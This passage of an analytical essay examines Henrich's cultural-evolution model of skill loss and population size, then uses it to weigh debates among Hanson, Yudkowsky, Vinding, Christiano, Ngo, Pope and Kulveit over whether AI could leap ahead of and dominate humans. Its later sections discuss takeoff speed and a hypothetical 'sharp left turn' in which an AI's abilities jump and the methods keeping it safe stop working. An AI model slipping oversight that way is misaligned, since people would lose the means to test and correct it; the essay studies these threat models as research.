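Skill holds steady when the change is zero. Dividing by β and rearranging gives ln N = α/β − 0.577, so the break-even number of learners is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The table sets β at 1 and shows how the outcome depends on the difficulty of the skill.

| α/β | Learners needed to break even | Change per generation, 1,000 learners | Change per generation, 4,000 learners |
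|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +1.48 | +2.87 |
| 7 | 620 | +0.48 | +1.87 |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.52 | +0.87 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.52 | −0.13 |

Each extra unit of α/β multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 7 still improves, though more slowly, but one with a ratio of 8 begins to deteriorate. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest techniques while still refining simpler ones. A gifted person may reinvent a lost technique, but it will disappear again if there are too few learners to make up for copying losses.

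N is the number of learners, which is smaller than the total population. For Tasmania, Henrich reduced an estimated population of 4,000 to about 1,000 learners by leaving out children and assuming that only one sex practised each skill. At that ratio, 1,670 learners would require a population of nearly 6,700.

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices, with α = 120 and β = 20. The typical novice scores 30, but by the formula the best of the 1,000 should score about 180. If that student trains the next class, the standard rises. In a class of 10, the best student should score about 88, so the standard would fall quickly.

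The archery example also shows how sensitive the break-even number is to β. With these values it is about 230. But Henrich writes that most of the novices score between 20 and 40, which would require a β of about 13 and raise the break-even number to about 5,700. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β for real crafts. Without such estimates, the equation shows the direction of each cause's effect, but it can't be used to calculate how many people a particular technology needs.

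### The disputed assumptions

The most disputed assumption is that every learner finds and copies the best person in the population. Henrich agrees that this is unrealistic, but argues that it makes his case harder to prove. If a population loses a skill even when everyone chooses the best teacher, it should lose the skill faster when people choose badly. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepts this defence for losses but notes that the same assumption makes gains easier to explain. Using the equation to explain why growing populations became more inventive therefore assumes the conditions most favourable to that conclusion.

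Henrich also considered learners who copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. By his equation, skill then changes *p* times as fast, but the break-even number stays the same. If everyone copies only their parents, *p* is zero and population size has no effect. Vaesen and colleagues think many small societies are close to this case, because ethnographers often report that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that people often start with their parents and later turn to someone better, especially when skill varies a lot. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

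The choice of a Gumbel distribution matters less. Vaesen replaced it with a normal distribution, in which the best person in a large population stands out less. The link between population and skill remained, but the population had to fall further to cause the same loss. Vaesen also tested a related model by Adam Powell and colleagues, who had tried to explain the appearance of complex tools and art in the Upper Palaeolithic. When learners copied at random or followed the majority, population size no longer made a difference.

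Other modellers, using different assumptions, have also found an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues describe a model by Lehmann and others in which large populations keep more separate techniques even when people copy at random, because a technique known to many people is less likely to disappear by chance. The general conclusion therefore depends less on Henrich's assumptions, though a model that agrees with his can still be wrong about how people learn.

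It is also unclear which population N should measure. Andersson and Read (2016) argue in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* that foraging groups are largely self-sufficient and usually number in the tens, so each group must be able to maintain almost all of its skills by itself. If 20 people are enough to maintain each skill, cutting a population from 20,000 to 5,000 should have no effect. They also argue that a learner needs long, close contact with an expert to acquire a difficult skill, which distant groups cannot easily provide. Ideas may therefore spread much farther than the skills needed to use them.

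*A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) argues that in very large populations, the number of similar options can grow until learners can no longer tell which one works best. Copying the best person then becomes impossible in practice, no matter how many good teachers there are.

Finally, the equation describes changes in how well people perform one skill, while Henrich applies it to the complexity of a whole set of tools. To connect the two, he has to assume that people abandon hard techniques as they get worse at them. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of a group whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90. The group might switch to simple hand lines, but it might also practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch.

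Andersson and Read conclude that population size cannot be the main driver of cultural complexity but may be one of several. That seems a fair reading of the model, since its equation contains α and β as well as N.

### Limits on growth

Taken literally, the equation lets average skill rise or fall forever at a constant rate. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added the assumption that knowledge becomes more costly to acquire as it accumulates. Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* suggests a simple version in which α grows in proportion to average skill. If α is *c* times average skill, the change reaches zero when

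average skill = β(0.577 + ln N) / c.

In this version, skill levels off. Increasing the number of learners, *N*, from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only 92%, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of *N*. A moderate improvement in learning has a larger effect. Halving *c*, so that learners lose half as much at any given level, doubles the ceiling.

Andersson and Read object that Mesoudi has confused skill with complexity. A more complicated technique takes more effort to learn, but greater skill may reduce wasted material and failures. They think the limit is better explained by improvement getting harder as people approach the best possible performance. Growth slows either way, but whether better learners could speed it up again depends on why it slows.

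### Copying fidelity

Other models concentrate on copying fidelity. Andersson and Read cite one by Lewis and Laland (2012), who found that high fidelity was crucial for culture to accumulate. Fidelity can matter as much as invention. If a population invents five techniques in each generation and passes on 90% of its existing ones, its stock settles at 50, where losses equal inventions. Doubling the rate of invention would raise the stock to 100, but so would passing on 95% instead of 90%, and passing on 99% would raise it to 500.

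Fidelity also limits how many steps a technique can have. Claes Andersson has adapted a model of primitive life forms, which make many errors when copying their genes, to argue that culture has a similar limit. Suppose each expert has five learners, and each learner gets any one step right 99% of the time. A learner's chance of copying all L steps is then 0.99^L, and the technique will persist only if 5 × 0.99^L is at least 1, which allows about 160 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the limit to about 1,600 steps, while keeping the original error rate and giving each expert 50 learners raises it to only about 390.

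These calculations treat errors only as losses, while in Henrich's equation variation among learners speeds up improvement. Both can be right, because experimenting does little harm when other people still know the original method but risks losing it when nobody else does. Andersson and Törnberg modeled copying fidelity and population size together and found that size mattered mostly in groups of fewer than about 15 people.

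Fidelity depends partly on individual minds, but Andersson and Read note that teaching and a well-arranged place to learn also help skills survive. Writing helps too. A culture can therefore improve its own copying, which allows longer techniques, some of which may improve copying further.

### Brains and culture growing together

Henrich's equation holds minds fixed while knowledge changes. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues let both evolve in a large computer simulation of genes and culture. As Henrich and colleagues describe it, the simulation began with a small population whose members did little social learning and had no special tendency to copy successful people outside the family. Every individual also got an extra chance to improve their knowledge alone, which should have worked against social learning. The population still came to rely heavily on learning from others. Its members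 evolved to learn in two stages, the second from people other than their parents, and selection favored those who were better at finding the most knowledgeable teachers.

In the "cultural brain" explanation of human evolution, an animal with a larger brain can learn and store more of the useful things that others know. This knowledge helps it get enough food to support the larger brain. Its descendants inherit a larger stock of knowledge, which makes still larger brains worthwhile. Henrich (2023) attributes the rapid growth of human brains over the last two million years to this process.

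Yudkowsky thinks human brains are mostly adapted to outwitting other people, which would give a different reason for the same brain growth. Henrich answers with evidence that when children could use their understanding of other minds either to learn from a partner or to manipulate one, they used it to learn, even when they lost out by doing so. But children have much more to learn than adults and fewer chances to gain from trickery, so their preferences are weak evidence about what drove selection among adults.

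The simulation shows that brains and culture can drive each other's growth, but not that this happened in human evolution. An increase in fossil skull size over time would fit Yudkowsky's account about as well as the cultural one. Evidence that knowledge began to accumulate before brains grew, or that brains grew fastest where groups were large and well connected, would favour the cultural account.

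### The start-up problem

Patel asked Henrich why more species have not built up a large body of knowledge if social learning is so useful. Henrich answered that brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, and an animal can use it either to solve problems alone or to learn from others. Where no animal knows much, there is little worth learning from others, so natural selection favours solving problems alone, but knowledge never accumulates if every animal does that.

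Suppose that a small addition to the brain is worth 2 units of benefit if an animal uses it to solve problems alone. If the animal uses it for social learning instead, it acquires a fifth of its group's useful knowledge. Social learning then yields 1 unit in a group with 5 units of knowledge and 10 units in a group with 50, so it is the better use only when the group has more than 10. But natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits that would appear only after the group had passed that threshold. Henrich calls this obstacle a valley that a lineage has to cross.

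He suggests that several conditions helped human ancestors across it between two and three million years ago. They were already large-brained primates with hands that could use tools. They may also have lived in groups of perhaps a few hundred as a defence against the many predators of the African savanna. In a larger group, someone is more likely to be doing something worth copying. If 1% of individuals have discovered a useful trick, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including one of them, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance.

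The last condition was a more changeable climate. Henrich thinks that a shift in the environment started the process in an ape that already had the other traits, and that no genetic change had to come first.

This explains why cumulative culture could be rare even if it is very valuable. However, Henrich chose the conditions already knowing the outcome, and some of them apply to other animals. Baboons have hands, spend much of their time on the ground and often live in large groups on the savanna, but have not accumulated comparable technology. If the difference is that human ancestors already had larger brains, then individual intelligence helped start the process that the culture explanation emphasizes.

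### How fast the environment changes

The changeable climate matters because it affects which way of adapting works best for animals. Genes can equip them with the right behaviour from birth, they can learn it from others, or they can work it out for themselves. Henrich told Patel that culture has the advantage when the environment changes slowly enough for the previous generation's knowledge to remain useful, but too quickly for genes to keep up.

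Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. As in the earlier example of imitators, the right behaviour is worth 10 units, or 7 to an animal that works it out alone. Learning it from others takes 0.5 off the 10, but after each change in the environment the learned behaviour is wrong for one generation, until an animal finds the new right one. Inheriting the behaviour takes nothing off, but genes need 1,000 generations to adapt to each change.

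| Generations between changes | Genes | Social learning | Individual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | **7** |
| 100 | 0 | **9.4** | 7 |
| 100,000 | **9.9** | 9.5 | 7 |

With these figures, social learning is best when changes come about 4 to 20,000 generations apart, or roughly every 100 to 500,000 years. The range is wide because cultural knowledge adjusts much faster than genes. Individual learning cannot disappear, however, because somebody must still find the new answer after each change.

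The same animal can also use all three methods, since different parts of its environment change at different rates. Sunlight and gravity hardly change, so genes can determine much of an animal's response to them. Prey may move from day to day, so a hunter has to look for it. The best ways to make traps and clothes change at a rate between these two.

### The question of credit

*The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarizes Henrich's book as claiming that humans dominate other creatures because of the products of cultural evolution, not because individuals are smart. Henrich's 2004 article is less one-sided, calling cumulative culture "the joint product" of evolved mental abilities and social and demographic factors. When two causes work jointly, there may be no fact about how much of the result each one caused.

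Suppose, very roughly, that a species' power is its individual ability multiplied by its accumulated knowledge. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, chimpanzees score 1 on both, and humans score 3 on ability and 100 on knowledge.

| | Knowledge = 1 | Knowledge = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability = 1** | 1 | 100 |
| **Ability = 3** | 3 | 300 |

Humans have 299 more units of power than chimpanzees. If ability rises first, it adds 2 units and knowledge then adds 297. If knowledge rises first, it adds 99 and ability then adds 200. The contribution of ability is therefore either 2 or 200, depending only on the order of the calculation. Yudkowsky's comparison with an investment portfolio fails here because the returns on stocks and bonds add, while ability and knowledge multiply.

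Ratios avoid the problem only if ability and knowledge are independent, and they probably aren't. If they were, ability would multiply power by 3 and knowledge would multiply it by 100, in whichever order they rose. But if chimpanzee minds cannot sustain more than a little knowledge, the hundredfold difference in knowledge would never have appeared without the threefold difference in ability. If culture drove the growth of brains, ability also depended on knowledge.

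If power is the product of intelligence and knowledge, the effect of raising one depends on the level of the other. Doubling human intelligence from 3 to 6 adds 300 units of power when knowledge is at 100, but only 3 when knowledge is at 1. Greater intelligence would therefore help someone with a library far more than someone stranded without useful knowledge.

A small difference in mental ability can determine whether a skill improves or declines over generations. In Henrich's equation, a skill with α = 8 and β = 1 declines by 0.52 per generation among 1,000 learners. If better minds reduce α by 10%, to 7.2, the skill improves by 0.28 per generation, and the number of learners needed to maintain it falls from about 1,670 to 750. Henrich's model can't be used to determine how much differences in ability matter between species, because he assumed that all human groups have the same mental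 abilities. Under that assumption, any difference between two groups learning the same skill has to come from the number of learners.

The history of invention gives some evidence that the main limit on human discovery was the supply of ideas, not the number of people able to combine them. Henrich points out that two or three people have often made the same breakthrough at about the same time, as with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This suggests that enough people could combine the necessary ideas once they were in circulation. But it does not rule out that a much abler person could have made the same discovery a century earlier from what was already known.

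Franklin's crew and the Polar Inuit show what can happen when people of ordinary ability lack knowledge. But there is no historical case of minds far more capable than human ones having access to everything humans know.

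## Whether a leap like the human one could happen again

Humans came to dominate chimpanzees within a few million years of splitting from them, a short time in evolutionary terms. Some writers infer that AI could pull as far ahead of humans, and perhaps as abruptly. But if most of the human gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, it may be impossible to repeat, because humans already accumulate knowledge.

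### Hanson's threshold

The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), after a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Yudkowsky's case relied on undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking, the general design of a mind as opposed to what it knows. A team that found a powerful insight might build an AI that was better at finding the next one, until after a few weeks the AI knew more than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky counted human domination of chimpanzees as evidence that such insights exist.

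Hanson answered that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support to cross a threshold. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but not enough to cross the threshold. A fairly small difference in ability could therefore have put only one of the two species above it, much as a few percentage points of copying success can decide whether a skill spreads or dies out. On this account, the outcome did not require a great advance in brain design.

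Hanson also explained why humans gained such a large lead. Latecomers to the farming and industrial revolutions still made big gains, but chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to benefit from human culture. In an earlier comment on Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he made the related point that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the brain changes of early humans could spread only as humans themselves spread. Innovations among humans also spread by imitation and communication, which limits the lead of whoever has them first.

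Yudkowsky's post is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who watch the first humans appear. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to share in the new economy of ideas, because even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade. The believer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

Whether people would be in the position of chimpanzees or of late industrialisers therefore depends on what they could copy from advanced AI and what they could offer it. Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to others. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs did trade improvements, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. These positions are compatible, because rival developers may be able to copy an AI's design even though human brains cannot. If so, Hanson's argument makes it less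 likely that one AI leaves all the others behind, but offers much less reassurance that AIs in general won't leave people behind.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. Hanson noted that they cannot do even the simplest human jobs, although they seem intelligent enough. He attributed this to temperament, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species and most animals refuse to take orders. If he is right, chimpanzees' inability to do human jobs is weak evidence about their intelligence.

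Hanson argued more broadly that powerful architectural insights are rare. In his view, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing power. The systems since trained on enormous amounts of text support both parts of that prediction. However, they acquire their knowledge through a general learning method rather than thousands of separate improvements made by hand, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

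### Zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding argues that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "zero-to-one" because humans have symbolic language and a technology that each generation improves, while chimpanzees have neither. A later mind could extend these but could not introduce them again. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a better theory could improve the predictions only slightly, and biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection. Humanity already harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, so a successor that harvested more would not be starting from zero.

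Vinding adds that this leap came between early humans and modern ones, not between chimpanzees and early humans. The first humans could presumably have learned physics if someone had taught them. The leap is therefore poor evidence of what a change to a single brain or machine could achieve by itself.

He also rejects the idea that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as human politics is to chimpanzees. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that people can already describe the limits of a computer built from an entire solar system. Physics limits how much it could compute, and the speed of light would delay messages between several such computers. Chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of humans.

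A group can understand an opponent in general terms and still be unable to resist it. The Aztecs and the Spaniards both had language and accumulated technology, so any difference between them was, in Vinding's terms, merely quantitative. Yet the Spaniards and their allies took the Aztec capital. A difference of degree can therefore bring dominance if it is large enough in the right areas.

Whether a difference is called zero-to-one also depends on what is counted. Chimpanzees have some culture, so they do not start at exactly zero. People routinely copy trained AIs but cannot make a working copy of a trained human mind. By Vinding's standard, that is a zero-to-one difference in favour of AI.

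### Perfect play in chess

Vinding's other target is a picture of intelligence in which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, a "village idiot" 90 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. On such a scale, all humans fit into a narrow band. He checks this against chess, where Elo ratings measure skill by results. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

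1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half.

An early beginner at chess is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. Carlsen's peak would then be nearly 2,600 points above the beginner but only about 700 below perfect play. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, while their hardware became about a million times more powerful.

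The estimate of 3600 is now out of date. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan gave the same figure in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, when the best engines (chess programs) were rated about 3200 to 3300. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Lc0 became the first engine to pass 3600 on that list, with 3610. By November 2026, Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines, listed Stockfish 19 at 3905 and a later development version at 3914. Engines are still improving. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version.

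Regan has since widened his estimate of perfect play to between 3500 and 4000 Elo, in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any possible opponent. If so, the Elo formula implies that no player could be more than about 200 points stronger, which would put the ceiling in the 3800s at most. Friedel's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) puts the ceiling at about 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw with best play, and that an engine of roughly that strength could always get a draw.

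These numbers do not share a scale, so they can't be corrected exactly. Pohl assigns Stockfish 19 a rating of 3905 and measures the other engines against it. He calls his unit "Celo" because he thinks engine ratings no longer correspond to human ones. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings of 4093 and 3829 for Stockfish 18 in two variants of chess. Pohl rates the same program 3875.

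Even so, a ceiling of 4000 would leave about 1,100 points above Carlsen's best, less than half the distance from a beginner to Carlsen, so Vinding's point about the width of the human range still holds. But the chess example gives little reason to expect that people could compete with better minds. If the scales did match, a player rated 2882 would lose almost every game against much stronger opponents, scoring 1.6% against one rated 3600 and about 0.2% against one rated 4000.

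Chess also has a ceiling because a sufficiently good defender can force a draw, and nobody knows of a similar guarantee in war, business or scientific research. Chess is more useful as evidence about speed. Computers took four decades to cross the human range, which suggests that AI may pass through human levels of skill slowly enough for people to notice. But progress in chess depended on specialised programs, and a more general system may not follow the same course.

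### One-time gains

Yudkowsky had already stated the culture objection himself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, he notes, so improvements in brain design may have contributed less than the Moon landing suggests. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking across centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, nobody can expect to gain as much by crossing it again.

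But perhaps humans have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it along the way. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of telepathic Einsteins who could transfer complete skills to one another perfectly, as AIs might. Compared with them, humans could be 1% of the way over the threshold instead of 99%.

The objector can reply that the first 1% mattered most. Suppose that a civilisation's power depends on the largest amount of thinking that any of its members can draw on. A simple formula reproduces Yudkowsky's example. In a population of *n*, each member has one unit of their own thinking and receives a share *s* of everyone else's, so the total is

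L = 1 + s(n − 1).

| Population | Share of others' thinking received | Thinking available to one member |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |

A thousand individuals who share 1% of their thinking outdo a hundred million who share none, but even if the thousand shared everything, they would fall far short of a hundred million who share 1%. In the larger population, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the total by a million, while going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99.

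The objection is valid but limited, because a gain much smaller than the first can still be very large. Any group with a 99-fold advantage in usable knowledge could probably dominate its rivals. The formula also assumes that everyone's thinking is equally useful and never duplicates anyone else's. Yudkowsky notes that noise or inefficiency would make the conclusion less clear.

He replies with a historical example, the printing press. Printing and the industrial revolution seemed to bring more gain than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain if speech had already brought most of the available gain. This shows that large gains continued after the first threshold, but it doesn't show how much of those gains came from better sharing. Printers worked in China for centuries before Gutenberg without setting off an industrial revolution there.

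Another version of the objection is that no mind can be more general than a human one. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, but Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. The idea is inspired by the computer science result that a machine able to simulate a universal computer can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that other computers can.

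Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication. Some people try to learn linear algebra and never understand it. An immortal person with endless paper could calculate every step of what happened in the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, but doing so would not give them von Neumann's understanding. An immortal mouse could pass the same formal test. A mind that could quickly build itself the right concepts for almost any problem would be more general than any human, so this threshold, if it exists, still lies ahead. He grants that more generality would bring little benefit if human-level thinking is enough to find nearly everything useful in nature.

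Together, the objections make a strong case that a leap like the human one would not happen again. If they are right, most of the human advantage comes from large numbers of people, shared knowledge and a capacity for abstract thought, and little of it from larger brains or better mental algorithms. There would then be no reason to expect an AI with a better brain than a person's to gain a comparable advantage over people.

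Yudkowsky replies that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice. But new gains have kept coming, and he sees no reason for them to stop now. He accepts that human ancestors crossed real thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are in the past, because humans cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

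The youth of the human species is decent evidence that humans are near the minimum ability needed to build a technological civilisation, for a reason Yudkowsky leaves out. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species able to build such a civilisation would probably do so before its brain had improved much further. But if brains and culture drove each other's growth for two million years, as Henrich believes, selection had a long time to improve people's ability to learn from one another, and humans may be well past the minimum for culture in particular.

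Yudkowsky's list of missing abilities makes further thresholds plausible but does not show how much crossing them would add. He concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. His opponents face the same problem, since they cannot show from history that the human threshold was the last.

### What evolution selected for

An AI could gain a great deal gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that the human case is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. He and Yudkowsky later debated this claim online. Ngo quotes and examines Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

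Christiano points out that natural selection in chimpanzees did not mainly favour making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Selection also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even when their group gains a lot. When the rewards for these abilities changed, human ancestors improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase more steadily.

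Ngo reduces this to two questions. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will consistently pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their systems. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 15%. But Ngo calls his estimates very rough, and says writing the post moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, because these arguments cover a small part of what matters.

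His answer to the first question depends on why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a 45% probability to Christiano's kind of explanation, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language, for instance, needs both a speaker and a listener with some reason to trust what the speaker says. However, other cooperative behaviour has evolved despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives.

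He gives a 40% chance that culture is not very useful to an animal until its other abilities are close to human ones. Once those abilities let the animal copy others more accurately, culture could quickly become much more valuable, because small gains in accuracy greatly increase how much knowledge accumulates. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without human-like general abilities. Either possibility would make sudden gains in AI more likely, because a new ability could become useful, or possible to build, only once the others were in place.

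On the second question, Ngo thinks AI researchers can overlook important ideas for years, as when the field dismissed neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The effect of an overlooked idea depends on how it combines with computing power. Suppose an idea doubles what any amount of computing can achieve. If researchers find it when they have 10 units of computing, they gain the equivalent of 10 more, but if they find it when they have 1,000, they gain 1,000. If extra computing can instead substitute for the missing idea, steady growth in computing will make up for the delay in finding it.

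Christiano can answer that his argument doesn't require researchers to be good at finding ideas. They only have to keep testing whether their systems are useful, whereas natural selection never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness as toolmakers. People can also fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, as Ngo acknowledges, so a system with uneven skills can be valuable long before it can do a whole job, while a wild animal has to manage everything itself. Ngo's best counter is that developers may be unable to train directly for what they want. They may instead train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, and important abilities could then still appear unexpectedly. He concludes that Christiano's argument is plausible but "far from fully convincing".

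A year later, in a published discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave a version of the argument that relies more directly on culture. He argued that chimpanzees evolved without a cumulative culture, so there was little selection pressure to direct their general intelligence towards technology. AIs train on human language and culture from the beginning, so he does not expect later systems to improve much by gaining access to them.

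The AI researcher Carl Shulman commented that other abilities could have similar effects. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps, it completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 90%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore greatly improve performance in programming, engineering or strategy. Shulman also suggested that AIs might develop forms of "super-culture" that do not work for humans. Ngo's point is persuasive about the culture that humans already have but does not cover these possibilities.

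Whether a takeoff counts as gradual also depends on the measure, as *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) explains. Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his gradual takeoff would be far faster than modern economies normally grow.

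### Learning that dies with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that human evolution is no evidence for sudden gains in AI. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

Pope compares how much an animal learns in its lifetime with how much its species learns through genes. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time. In most species, what individuals learn disappears when they die, but human culture preserved some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic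 evolution. The leap needed no sudden improvement in the brain, because individuals had been learning all along and now had a way to preserve what they learned.

AI developers, he argues, do not waste learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computing into one large training run rather than millions of small ones whose results they discard. They do train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing all that work would help, but it could not produce a jump like the human one.

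The estimate of 100,000 is fragile because an update to a brain and a generation of natural selection are not comparable units, but Pope's mechanism does not depend on the exact figure. He also accepts that AI could take off quickly for other reasons, such as AIs speeding up AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects those processes to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He therefore concludes that forecasts of a sudden takeoff should be based on how AI works rather than on human evolution.

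Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on what they have acquired in many ways besides genes, including imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In some parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons are "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If passing on a lifetime's learning were as valuable as Pope suggests, Kulveit thinks, it would be odd for animals with these ways of doing it to leave most of the benefit unused.

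He suggests instead that cultural ideas may have begun to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, starting a second evolutionary process much faster than the genetic one. This process could have discovered fire, symbolic language and trade. Its start would then have mattered, rather than how much information parents could pass to their children. As an extreme illustration, he imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a magical advantage. Animals could have plenty of capacity to transmit the string and gain nothing until one of them happened upon it.

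Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause of the human leap from modern people. Their unusual ability to absorb knowledge may be a result of living with culture for thousands of generations, not what started culture. Pope argues that evolution is no guide to AI if people understand why humans advanced so suddenly and that cause is absent from AI. Kulveit denies that people understand the cause, so he thinks evolution cannot be ruled out as a guide.

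Pope is right that in other species, what an animal learns often persists after it dies, as the experiments with bumblebees and chimpanzees also show. The mirror neurons are weaker support, because macaques, in which researchers first found them, are not very good at imitation. Pope could also narrow his claim to say that only humans kept improving on what they inherited. That would fit the evidence better but leave the cause of the improvement unexplained, and without knowing the cause, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks an equivalent.

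However, Kulveit's reply does not restore the original inference, because if nobody knows why the human leap was sudden, it is not evidence that AI will leap. He thinks the uncertainty slightly favours sudden change, since a new kind of cultural process among AIs might also find many advantages quickly. He adds that AI still learned inefficiently in 2023. If a person explained something new to GPT-4, it retained none of it in the next conversation. Pope's figures cover the computing that developers devote to training, but not what systems learn in use and then lose.

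### Speed and extent

Christiano, Pope and Kulveit are arguing mainly about how fast AI will improve, which leaves open how capable it could become. If AI ability doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, the same total gain as a thousandfold jump in a week. Christiano writes in his essay that the main disagreement is not about what happens once a superintelligent AI exists. Someone could accept everything he and Pope say about evolution and still expect AI to far surpass people eventually.

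Vinding's zero-to-one argument and Yudkowsky's reply about thresholds concern how much there is left to gain. They are less informative about timing, because a species can cross a threshold slowly. At most, they show that humans have already made one very large gain by beginning to accumulate knowledge, and that AI would need other sources for a comparable lead. More reliable reasoning and better sharing of knowledge are plausible sources, but we would need evidence about AI, rather than comparisons with chimpanzees, to know whether they would be enough.

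In Hanson's argument, a threshold explains how a small difference in ability could produce a huge difference in power, and chimpanzees' inability to copy humans explains why the gap stayed open. For AI, his point about copying matters most to who gains, because it supports Bostrom's view that several projects would probably go through a slow takeoff together.

A slow takeoff would also give people time to test AI systems, regulate them and correct mistakes, but that time would help only if they could use it. *Homo sapiens* existed for more than 200,000 years before mammal extinction rates first rose worldwide, but chimpanzees could not use that time to prevent human dominance.

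## What the culture explanation implies for a single AI system

Suppose two AI systems both reason somewhat better than any person. One starts with no human knowledge, while the other, like the leading AI systems of 2026, has learned from most of what people have written. The culture explanation predicts that the first will stay weak for a long time, like a gifted child who grew up alone. It is much less reassuring about the second, which starts with a large part of what made humans powerful.

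### Alice, Bob and the atomic bomb

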